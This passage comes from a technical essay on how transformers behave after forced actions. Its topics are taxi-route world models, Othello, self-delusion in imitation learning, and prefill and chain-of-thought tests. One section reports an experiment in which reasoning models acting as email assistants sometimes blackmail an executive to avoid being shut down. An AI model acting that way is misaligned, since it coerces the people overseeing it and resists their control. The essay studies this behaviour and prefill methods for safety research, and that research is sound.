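The team also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They had the model generate routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections, then ran an algorithm that traced each route across Manhattan. The algorithm drew the real street for each legal move. For an illegal move, it added a nonexistent street in that direction, ending where the most subsequent moves would be possible. In the map shown for the random-walk model, these added streets could be at most half a mile long, and no intersection could have more than four exits.

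The resulting map looks little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled northwest run east, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets beneath them.

A model that has the right streets but occasionally outputs a wrong direction could produce a map like this. To test that explanation, the team changed one direction at random in some correct routes, so that the share of invalid routes matched the model's. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not random mistakes of this kind.

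The errors could still come from a network that has a correct map but the wrong location. Such a network may choose a move that would be legal at the other location, and its next moves may fit that location too. To fit these moves into a map, the algorithm would have to connect the taxi's real position to some distant corner. Changing one direction in an otherwise correct route does not reproduce this, because the rest of the route still fits the nearby streets. The comparison therefore rules out one way a network with a good map could give bad directions, but it does not rule out a mistaken location.

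The drawn map also combines the errors from all 6,400 routes. About 20% of the random-walk model's routes in this test were invalid, but Beckmann and colleagues found that only 8.5% included an illegal move. Most of the other invalid routes presumably stayed on real streets and ended in the wrong place. A model can therefore make a legal move at nearly every step and still produce several hundred false streets on the map.

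### The same test in Othello

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two existing transformers that predict the next move in Othello. One was trained on championship games, the other on artificial games made of legal moves. The two scored about equally on the usual checks.

| Measure | Championship games | Artificial games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression score | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Valid games, 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
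| Valid games, 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Valid games, 50% random detours | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Valid games, 50% adversarial detours | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The model trained on artificial games passed every test, so a transformer can pass them. Vafa told MIT that games between random players would in theory include every possible move, even the bad ones a champion would avoid. A forced bad move would then be common in that model's training data but rare in the data of the model trained on champions' games.

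In both domains, the models with better compression scores also handled detours better. Vafa and colleagues take this as support for the view that training leaves a model with an incoherent picture of its world, and that this incoherence makes the model fragile when it is forced off its usual path. But the two tests would also agree if both were sensitive to some other weakness. The random-walk taxi model is the best one to examine for such a weakness, because it failed the compression test half the time but handled most detours well.

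### Looking for the map inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues studied the activations inside this model, which has 48 layers. At each step of a route, the activations at any one layer form a list of 1,600 numbers. For every intersection, the team averaged these lists over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction representing that intersection. They decoded the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations.

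At layer 18, this method identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new routes. That adds only a little, since Vafa and colleagues had already used a probe to read the position correctly 99% of the time and did not regard this as proof of a coherent map. A probe can also find information that the network barely uses, as the Sokoban experiments showed.

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention the team calls teleportation. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. After the taxi arrived at one, they edited the activations at layer 11, subtracting the direction for that intersection and adding the direction for the other. If the network uses these directions to choose its move, it should now select the move that leads to the destination from the other intersection.

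It did so in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the edit used the direction for a random intersection and none without an edit. The edit worked in more than half of the trials for 94.0% of 4,202 intersections. The network therefore uses its encoded position to choose moves, at least when the taxi has just set off and the destination is one move away.

A map includes the connections between places as well as the places themselves. The team used two tests to check whether the network represents these connections. First, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a legal move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most at the next step. The correct neighbour's direction grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. Second, they trained probes to predict, from the activations, where each possible move would lead. On intersections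 left out of their training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% when the team shuffled the answers.

The evidence that the models represent connections between places is weaker than the evidence that they represent the places themselves. When the team repeated the insertion test on two smaller random-walk models, the correct neighbour was in the top five for only 39.7% and 17.5% of streets, even though both models navigated better than the large one. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that a low score on this test does not show that a model lacks the streets, possibly because the test supplies only one earlier position and the models normally use several. They may be right, but then the main causal test can fail to detect street knowledge, and the evidence that the smaller models have it comes from a probe.

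The network also encodes the compass direction of the destination. When the team removed this information, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Staying on real streets and getting to the right place depend on partly separate computations, so a detour test that counts only completed routes doesn't show which one failed.

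### A weak signal among overlapping places

If the network has a usable map, something else must explain the illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues trace them to the way the network stores positions. It represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and about 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among those directions. The directions therefore overlap, an arrangement called superposition, so activity that represents one intersection partly counts towards others.

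The effect is easy to write down. Let *h* be the current activations, *c̄* their overall average, and $u_T$ the direction for the taxi's true intersection, scaled to length 1. Then

$$h - \bar{c} = w\,u_T + r$$

where *w* is the strength of the signal for the true position and *r* is everything else. Another intersection, with direction $u_n$ at an angle θ to the true one, gets a score of

$$w\cos\theta + r \cdot u_n$$

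The wrong intersection outscores the true one when

$$r \cdot u_n > w\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

A wrong intersection can therefore win because the interference has grown, because the true signal *w* has weakened, or because the two directions are similar. The repair experiments restored weak signals to a strength of 509. At that strength, a wrong intersection whose direction is almost unrelated to the true one (cosine 0.08) needs interference of more than 468 to win. When the signal falls to 171, the median in the worst group of failures on ordinary generated routes, it needs more than 157.

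Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal exits tend to have similar directions, so the network is most likely to confuse places where the same moves are allowed. It can correct itself afterward because it works out its position partly from its own recent estimates. In rides of 27 to 34 moves, decoding accuracy fell from 99.8% to 14.8% when the team erased the position information from all earlier steps. Keeping the latest six positions raised it to 91.7%.

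The network made the illegal moves when the signal was weaker or the interference stronger. To test whether these conditions caused the moves, the team weakened the signal and added noise on routes where the network had tracked its position correctly, and the network began to make illegal moves. On routes where the network was about to make an illegal move, restoring the signal or clearing the interference lowered the probability of that move much more than random edits of the same size did.

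### One forced move and many

To test whether forced moves set off this process, the team then ran the adversarial detour test on 10,000 pairs of intersections, with a 75% detour rate. At each detour, they forced the least likely legal move that still allowed the model to reach the destination within the 100-move limit. The model stopped at the destination on 63.6% of rides, made an illegal move on 25.6%, and stopped somewhere else on 10.7%.

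Single forced moves did not seem to disturb the network. The position signal changed about as much from one step to the next when the testers chose the move as when the model did, and so did the interference. This makes sense because the model's input records the executed move the same way no matter who chose it.

Repeated detours did the damage by taking the taxi far from its destination, since the least likely legal move nearly always points away from it. By move 60, the median ride was about 30 moves from its destination. The testers let the taxi head back only then, because the limit was approaching.

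Training had hardly covered such situations. In the random walks, the destination was where the walk stopped, typically 9 moves from the start. A walk that has already used 40 moves and is still 20 or more from its end must cover that distance in its remaining moves, and random walks rarely do this. Such states made up 0.4% of those in held-out routes generated like the training data and 32.3% of those in the detour test, about 80 times as many. Almost any long route is new to the model as an exact sequence, so novelty alone cannot be the problem. The forced routes were also improbable as a whole, because each forced move multiplies the likelihood ratio for the history by another factor.

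The position signal was weaker both far from the destination and on improbable routes. The team kept a route fixed and replaced only its destination in the input with a more distant one. The signal weakened in 86.5% of cases, which gives some support to distance as a cause. But changing the destination also changes how probable the route is, so the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

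The model also made illegal moves when it chose every move itself, which is the best evidence that forcing is not itself the cause. It did so on 8.5% of rides between pairs of points a median of 32 moves apart, and these errors showed the same combination of weak signal and interference. About 15.0% of the states on those rides were at least 40 moves into the ride and 20 from the goal, a smaller share than in the detour test but a far larger one than in training.

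The comparison of single moves is less secure. Beckmann and colleagues compared forced and chosen moves without matching them for distance from the goal or number of moves taken, which both affect the signal. The detour rules make the groups differ, because forcing stops when the remaining moves are just enough to reach the goal, and the model chooses every move after that. These differences could hide a real effect of forcing.

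A small effect could also matter if it accumulates. Suppose each forced move lowered the signal by 3 units more than a chosen move did. That difference would be hard to see against normal variation, but if the reductions added up, 45 forced moves would lower the signal by an extra 135. This is more than the 116-unit gap between the median signal in harmless mix-ups (360) and in a group that led to illegal moves (244). A better comparison would take two copies of the same route at the same point, force a move in one, let the model choose in the other, and follow both for several steps.

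### What went wrong in the compression test

Beckmann and colleagues propose the same explanation for the compression scores. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection, and the failures arose later, in the long continuations.

They confirmed this by changing only the destination. At each of 60 intersections, they kept the same two 12-move routes and tried destinations at seven distances. Here are four of those distances.

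| Distance to goal (moves) | Compression score | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 21–30 | 0.817 | 0.27 |
| 46–60 | 0.400 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

The score collapsed as the goal moved away, even though the two routes and the place where they met were the same in every row. The metric therefore seems to test whether the network can produce 30 long routes without an error more than whether it recognises that two routes lead to one place.

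Vafa and colleagues could reply that a state, in their definition, includes the destination as well as the intersection, so a model that handles a corner correctly for nearby goals and badly for distant ones has failed to recover some of the states. That reply is consistent, but it means a low score no longer implies that the network's map of the streets is incoherent. They do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026.

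The metric can also overrate a model, because the model can predict the same wrong continuations after two different routes. In a small random-walk model that Beckmann and colleagues trained themselves, the compression score was 0.404 after 200 updates, when 98% of the model's routes still left the map.

### How much the repair recovered

If failures come from a weak position signal, strengthening that signal should prevent some of them. Throughout all three original tests, the team tracked the taxi's true position outside the model and, after every move, added the direction for that intersection to the activations at layer 11.

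| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes without illegal moves, no detours | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour success | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For detours, success rose by 8.8 percentage points out of a possible 36.9. With 1,000 rides, a change that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but about three-quarters of the failures remained.

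Some of those failures would not be position errors in any case. In the run of 10,000 rides, about 29% of the failures stopped in the wrong place without making an illegal move, and these may have more to do with the decision to stop. But even if every ride the repair saved would otherwise have ended in an illegal move, it saved only about a third of such rides. The added signal may have been too weak for the worst cases, since the team added a fixed amount at one layer, or interference may still have outweighed it. The detours may also disrupt something besides how the network tracks position.

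The repair's success also supports only a limited conclusion. Because the testers supplied the correct position, the result shows that the network can use that position, not that it had computed it. The added direction may also carry information about which moves are legal. The team could read the exact set of legal moves from the directions at layer 31 for 99.4% of intersections, although the repair used the directions at layer 11. Part of the improvement might therefore come from information about which exits exist, which would help even a network with no representation of how the streets connect.

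### Why the detour scores do not match

With adversarial detours at a rate of 75%, the large random-walk model scores 0.51 in Vafa and colleagues' paper and 63.1% in Beckmann and colleagues' paper. The two scores measure slightly different things. Vafa and colleagues report the fraction of routes that are valid, while Beckmann and colleagues count a ride as a success only if the model outputs the end marker at the destination.

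In the run of 10,000 rides, about 74% contained no illegal move, but only 63.6% ended correctly. Vafa and colleagues treat a misplaced end marker as illegal in their other tests, so their definition of a valid route may be close to the stricter one, but they do not specify this for the detour test.

Sample size probably also contributes to the 12-point gap. A standard error of 0.05 around 0.51 implies only about 100 routes, and the gap is a little over twice the combined error. The repair's improvement to 72% should be measured from 63.1%, which comes from the same code and definition of success, rather than from 51%.

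### Did the detour test rank the models correctly?

Forced detours may still distinguish models that have a usable map from models that don't, whatever causes the random-walk model's failures. Beckmann and colleagues applied their measurements to all three original transformers and to two smaller random-walk models from another team. One of the smaller models also learned to predict its own next internal state.

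| Model | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where teleporting usually works | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, extra objective | 99.9% | 87.1% | 78.5% |

The detour test correctly identifies the main division among the models. The two that almost always fail on detours are also the two in which few intersections can be reliably decoded. The decoding measurements used routes of the kind each model had trained on, so unfamiliar situations cannot explain the low figures.

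The choice of method explains part of these results. Vafa and colleagues' probe found the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-path model. In a separate experiment on that model, Beckmann and colleagues reached 92.3% with a trained probe but only 53.9% with their averaging method. The model therefore contains information about position, but edits based on the probe worked only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits based on the averages. On the random-walk models, the averaged directions worked in over 80% of trials. The shortest-path model seems to represent position in a form that a probe can extract but that has little general influence on its moves. It does represent direction well, since steering its internal representation of heading turned the taxi to within about 26 degrees of the chosen heading, compared with 18 degrees for the large random-walk model. Following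 a shortest path may mostly require heading roughly the right way along familiar sequences.

The three random-walk models all have nearly perfect decoding, yet their detour scores range from 63.1% to 78.5%. These differences match how often each model loses track of its location. On long rides without detours, the wrong intersection ranked first at 1.52% of steps for the large model, 0.56% for the small one, and 0.24% for the one with the extra objective. The smaller models had also trained on about six times as much data, counting repeats, which may explain why they were more reliable.

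The same pattern appears during training. Between 45,000 and 300,000 updates, the share of intersections that could be decoded reliably in Beckmann and colleagues' own small model rose only from 97.6% to 99.6%, while its detour success rose from 59.5% to 77.0%. A long detour requires dozens of correct steps in a row, so a small drop in the error rate at each step greatly increases the chance of completing it.

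### Two meanings of "having a map"

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model by the sequences a model generates. A model has recovered Manhattan if it accepts every legal route and no others, apart from a small allowance for low probabilities. By that standard, the random-walk model fails regardless of what Beckmann and colleagues found inside it. Someone who needs directions after a road closure would also care more about whether the directions work than about the model's activations.

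But Vafa and colleagues also attributed the failures after detours to incoherent world models. That explanation remains reasonable for the shortest-path models, although their training included no examples of recovering from a wrong move. For the random-walk model, the internal evidence suggests that the network has a mostly accurate map but tracks its position unreliably in situations that were rare in training. The repair was incomplete, so there may be other causes, but a network that had never learned the streets would not have responded to teleportation so consistently.

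The two explanations would lead to different remedies. If the map were wrong, the model would need to relearn the streets. If the network loses track of its position when it is far from its goal late in a ride, training on more routes of that kind should help, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest.

A modified detour test could also separate the effect of forcing from the effect of distance. The testers could force just as many unlikely moves but choose them so that the taxi circles within ten moves of its destination. The original results hint that distance matters. Random detours at a rate of 75% left 0.74 of routes valid, compared with 0.51 for adversarial ones, and random detours push the taxi outwards less consistently. But a random detour can also pick the move the model had proposed, so those routes included fewer real overrides. If routes still failed close to the destination with the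 same number of overrides, that would mean forcing itself causes some of the failures.

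## What happens when a language model continues words it did not choose?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding program draws one and adds it to the text. Each token is an action that becomes part of the network's next input, which is the whole text so far.

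Testers force a language model's actions by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's turn themselves and letting the model continue. A prefilled token stays in the model's input until the text exceeds the maximum length the model can process, whereas a forced move in Amidar dropped out of the network's input after a few frames.

A prefilled token produces the same activations as the same token sampled by the model, provided the formatting is identical. But a long prefill can be extremely improbable as a whole, even if it is made of ordinary words. If each of 30 prefilled tokens had a probability of 10%, the model would write that passage about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

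### Mistaking an action for evidence

People usually have reasons for what they write, and a model trained to predict their text learns to infer those reasons. If the text describes an expert opening a particular drawer, the model can infer that the expert knew something was in it. This inference fails if the model chose the drawer itself, or if a tester chose it at random.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this failure self-delusion. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on recordings that include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not the expert's prior knowledge of where the prize was. When the model picks a box itself, it predicts with certainty that the prize will be there, because the opened box always held the prize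 in the recordings.

The same thing happens, less drastically, with an expert who makes mistakes. Suppose there are two equally likely hidden states, θ = 1 and θ = 2, and the expert picks the matching action 90% of the time. The model's input now contains action 1. If the model reads it as the expert's choice, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

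If whoever chose the action did not know θ, the choice carries no information about it. The action is then an intervention, and the belief should stay where it was:

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid do(a{=}1)) = 0.5$$

The difference also affects what the model does next. When it predicts the expert's next choice in the same situation, it gives action 1 a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, but the correct probability is 0.5. A tester who forced action 1 and then saw the model repeat it might conclude that the model had already preferred action 1.

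Seeing the results of its actions does not always correct a model that mistakes those actions for an expert's. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling task with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any one other arm, to a third. But if the model also counts its own pull as the expert's, it multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1, or six. Together these updates double the odds, so the model is more confident in arm 3 after losing than it was before the pull.

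In one published run, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best. In another it mostly pulled arm 2, and in a third it found arm 1. When the calculation treated past actions as interventions, the model was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

This problem is separate from distribution shift. Better training on the expert's recordings does not remove it, because the inference is correct for those recordings. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts and the expert then reveals what it would have done, much as in DAgger. They say that learning the same thing from recordings alone is an open problem. They also note that the error is small when the input reveals the hidden facts, as it largely did for the taxi transformer, whose input named the destination.

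One suggestion for chat models is to treat the model's own tokens as interventions and the user's tokens as observations. A prefill fits neither category well, because it appears in the model's turn but someone else chose it. If that person knew something relevant, the model would be right to treat the text as evidence.

### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may depend on this text, or the network may have computed the answer before writing the text. Researchers test which is true by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

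In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the later sentences no longer changed the answer, the model had probably written them after the conclusion was fixed. They used eight tasks, and the model did better on seven of them when it reasoned first. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) adapted this test and a second one, which corrupts the reasoning instead of shortening it. Models that had reasoned by splitting the question into smaller ones changed their answers much more often when their reasoning was corrupted.

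*LIFT* (2025) measures truncation with probabilities instead of final answers:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the answer and the *r*s are the reasoning steps. If removing step *i* and everything after it lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The paper uses this truncation to check its other measures because an unnatural inserted step can itself cause distribution shift.

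Truncating a model's reasoning forces it to answer at a point where it would have kept writing, but doesn't add any reasoning that the model didn't write. This is the reverse of a forced pause in Sokoban. If the answer changes, the missing sentences may have contained something necessary, or the model may just have had less computation to work with.

### Inserted sentences and resampled ones

If foreign text disturbs a model, a tester can instead look for suitable text that the model would have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with inserting foreign text in *Thought Branches*. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise.

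In the main scenario, the model is an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that an executive who is having an affair will shut it down at 5 p.m., and it sometimes resorts to blackmail. The researchers used four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, for instance by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative.

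Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning on a different run. For the rest, the team had the model write many candidate sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

Sentences from the first three sources barely changed how often the model blackmailed. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, including reductions of up to 100%. The table shows the immediate effect on the reasoning next to the insertion and includes results from a separate experiment on mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence and kept its plan.

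| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
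| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the foreign sentences changed the immediate plan nearly as often as the resampled ones did, yet they hardly affected the outcome. The model probably returned to its original plan later. The table covers only 128 characters on either side of the insertion, so it would not show a later reversal.

The mathematics results were partly the reverse. Handwritten sentences changed the plan most often, and resampled ones were the most likely to have no effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context, so text the model did not write may have weak effects only in decisions like the blackmail one.

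It is also unclear why the resampled sentences worked better. They tend to respond to what the model has just written, as in "However, that's speculative", whereas a handwritten sentence like "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear in almost any context. The resampled sentences may work better because they fit the context, not because the model generated them. Probability alone does not seem to explain the difference, because sentences chosen by an agent with access to the model's token probabilities were still less effective than resampled ones.

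When researchers select among sentences that the model wrote itself, every candidate follows the same text. A transformer computes its activations from that text, so the activations are identical up to the point where the candidates diverge. This avoids the problem of the gridworld agent that sometimes miscounted, where an unusual action was a sign of an unusual hidden state.

After a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared, then compared the outcomes with the originals. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. Removing them completely changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For a choice between two outcomes at around 50%,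 these values correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The team treats the self-preservation finding as a null result about what the model writes, since a motive could influence the network without appearing in the text.

### Reasoning written by someone who knew the answer

Another experiment in the same paper closely resembles the situation Ortega and colleagues describe. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model give the hinted answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

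They then removed the hint from the question, prefilled the first few sentences of that reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with one more sentence each time. The hinted answer became more common as the prefill grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence.

Some increase was inevitable because each chain of thought ended in the hinted answer. But the increase was gradual, which suggests that the hint biased many small choices about which facts to mention and when to reconsider. In the full set of responses, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is about to backtrack, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

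The unhinted model may have followed the prefill because the prefill's one-sided arguments were persuasive. It may also have treated the confident tone as evidence that the writer had good grounds for the answer, which would be the error Ortega and colleagues warn about. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could keep the arguments the same and vary only how certain the writer sounds.

### Did the model mean to say it?

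Prefilling lets an experimenter put a word in a model's turn that the model was not about to write. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published an experiment using this method in 2025 and gives a fuller account in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

The researchers showed Claude a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked for the first word that came to mind. They prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether Claude had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Claude usually answered that it was an accident.

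The network could have arrived at that answer in two ways. It might have reread the sentence and worked out that "bread" was an unlikely response. Or it might have used what it had computed before the word appeared, including its own prediction of the next word. The text is the same in both cases, so the researchers changed the earlier activations to tell them apart.

The researchers computed a concept vector for each word. For "bread", they recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. They then added this vector to the activations at the sentence before the prefilled answer. With the vector added, Claude often said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason for having thought of it.

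Three controls narrow down the cause:

- Adding the vector for a random other word tested whether any disturbance would do. The match with the prefilled word turned out to matter.
- Adding the matching vector after the prefill, at the question about intention, did not have a similar effect.
- The researchers also asked the model to copy out the sentence during the injection, to make sure they had not simply overwritten its reading of the text.

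The output was "bread" in every case, so the model's report must have depended partly on its activations from before that word. The experiment is the language-model version of the probe test that distinguishes the square an agent intended to reach from the one it reached.

The added vector may have made bread seem relevant to the sentence. A network that worked out its likely answer afresh would then also arrive at "bread", so the result does not show that the network looked up a stored intention. The researchers acknowledge that the network could use anything between the raw text and a finished prediction. The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the layers, but this does not show which of these the network used.

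Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many other models showed it to a lesser degree. The comparison uses each model's largest reduction across many layers and injection strengths, with 50 trials per combination. With 50 trials, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so picking the best combination will tend to exaggerate the effect. The researchers used only one or a few prompts per experiment and describe the ability in general as highly unreliable.

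A related experiment without prefills tested whether a model would report an injected thought after a concept vector was added to its activations. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. These rates depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, a model's sensitivity to a concept injected into earlier text rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works in AI models, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's activations contained signs of detection even when its answers denied any injection, so a denial is weak evidence that the network did not detect one.

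### Does a model notice text it did not write?

A model that can tell a prefill from its own writing may respond to being tested as well as to the words. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured two separate reactions: detection, in which the model correctly identifies inserted text when asked, and resistance, in which its continuation abandons the position in the prefill.

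A model might reject a harmful prefill for its content alone, so the researchers needed topics on which a model has a steady view but no strong reason to object. They generated 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and asked each model about them in seven wordings. They kept the questions that a model always answered the same way, which left eight models with enough questions. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer.

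Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its usual choice, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. With more helpful questions, it detected 95% of those placed in its reasoning.

Detection and resistance often came apart. The published rates for insertions in Opus 4.5's reasoning imply roughly the following split.

| | Returned to its usual choice | Followed the inserted text |
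|---|---|---|
| Identified the text as inserted | 24% | 11% |
| Claimed the text as its own | 25% | 40% |

The two reactions are somewhat connected, because the share of cases in the top left cell differs from the roughly 17% expected if they were unrelated. But in about half of the cases in which the model went back to its usual choice, it did not detect the insertion. Across all models and types of insertion, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

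Detection was also affected mainly by a mismatch in style, while resistance was affected mainly by a mismatch in opinion. When the inserted text opposed the model's usual choice instead of supporting it, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high, depending on the model. A model may therefore abandon a prefill simply because the text conflicts with its usual choice. That result is useful for testing whether a preference survives a forced statement, much like an agent's return to its route after a forced step.

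Longer transcripts are harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues presented models with records of seriously harmful behaviour as their own past actions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. The team had no comparable records that the model had produced itself, so they could not measure how often it would disown records of its own behaviour.

They could make that comparison for ordinary software-repair tasks, and it revealed several other influences on the models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every transcript, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the repair had succeeded. The evaluation software had also inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages when reloading them. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them changed the results substantially. As with the robot simulations,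 a tester should first reload an unedited transcript and check that the model treats it as it did the original.

### Changes in the model's predictions

A network can also react to foreign text without any question about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

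Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. An entropy of 0.02 nats is equivalent to giving one token a probability of about 99.7% and another the rest, while 1.74 nats is equivalent to an even choice among nearly six tokens.

Web text differs from chat in many ways, so the fairer comparison uses five chat models that all answered the same 20 prompts. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This held in both directions for every pair, so the cannot be explained by one model's text being easier to predict. The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. It was also absent in the base version of Llama, which was trained to predict text but not further trained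 as an assistant.

Part of the cause is surprise, meaning how low a probability the network had assigned to the token it then received. G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of surprise and showed that changing it changes the entropy of the next prediction. Chat models also largely settle on a topic before writing the first word of their response to an open-ended prompt, and prefilling a different topic raises entropy. This supports the idea that the model has an intention that a prefill can contradict. Models could also report prefills when asked, but through a different mechanism, which operated only just before the report.

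Forced text may make a model's next words more variable, whatever the text is about. If a tester prefills a sentence expressing doubt and the answers become more varied, the doubt may not be the cause. The tester could check by also prefilling a neutral sentence to which the model assigns the same probability, and comparing the answers.

### Reading activations on foreign text

Researchers often train probes on text the model did not write, because prepared examples are easier to collect and label than the model's own output. A probe trained this way is useful only if the network represents the quantity it measures the same way in both kinds of text.

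G. and Lindsey found that Llama apparently represents surprise and entropy differently when it reads its own text than when it reads text from another source. They grouped the model's activations by the surprise of the incoming token, and separately by the entropy of the next prediction, and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve both in the assistant model on its own text and in the base model on web text, but the curves from the two settings lay in nearly perpendicular directions. They then kept the assistant model and the chat format fixed and changed only whether Llama or a small Qwen model had written the responses. The directions for the two sets of responses were still nearly perpendicular.

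A linear probe would have trouble with such a change. Suppose that a quantity *q* moves the activations along a direction *v* when the model reads its own text, and that a probe trained on foreign text scores activations along a direction *w*. When *q* changes by Δ*q*, the probe's score changes by

$$\Delta q\,(w \cdot v) = \Delta q\,\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two directions. At 90 degrees the score does not change at all, even though the network still represents the quantity and a probe trained on the model's own text could read it.

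This result concerns surprise and entropy, which are closely tied to whether the model wrote the text. Topics, facts or plans may keep the same direction whether or not the model wrote the text. The near-perpendicular angles may also be partly due to noise. Llama is rarely uncertain on its own text, so some of its averages probably come from few tokens, and errors in an average make two directions look less alike than they are. The replacement text came from a model with 3 billion parameters, so the responses may have differed in quality as well as authorship.

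The direct test is to train one probe on the model's own text and another on inserted text, with the same labels, and test each probe on both kinds of text. A prefill experiment would also need a third set of examples, taken from what the model writes after a prefill. In these examples the model's own words follow inserted text, and a probe that works on either kind of text alone could still fail on the mixture.

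## How should success or failure after a forced action be read?

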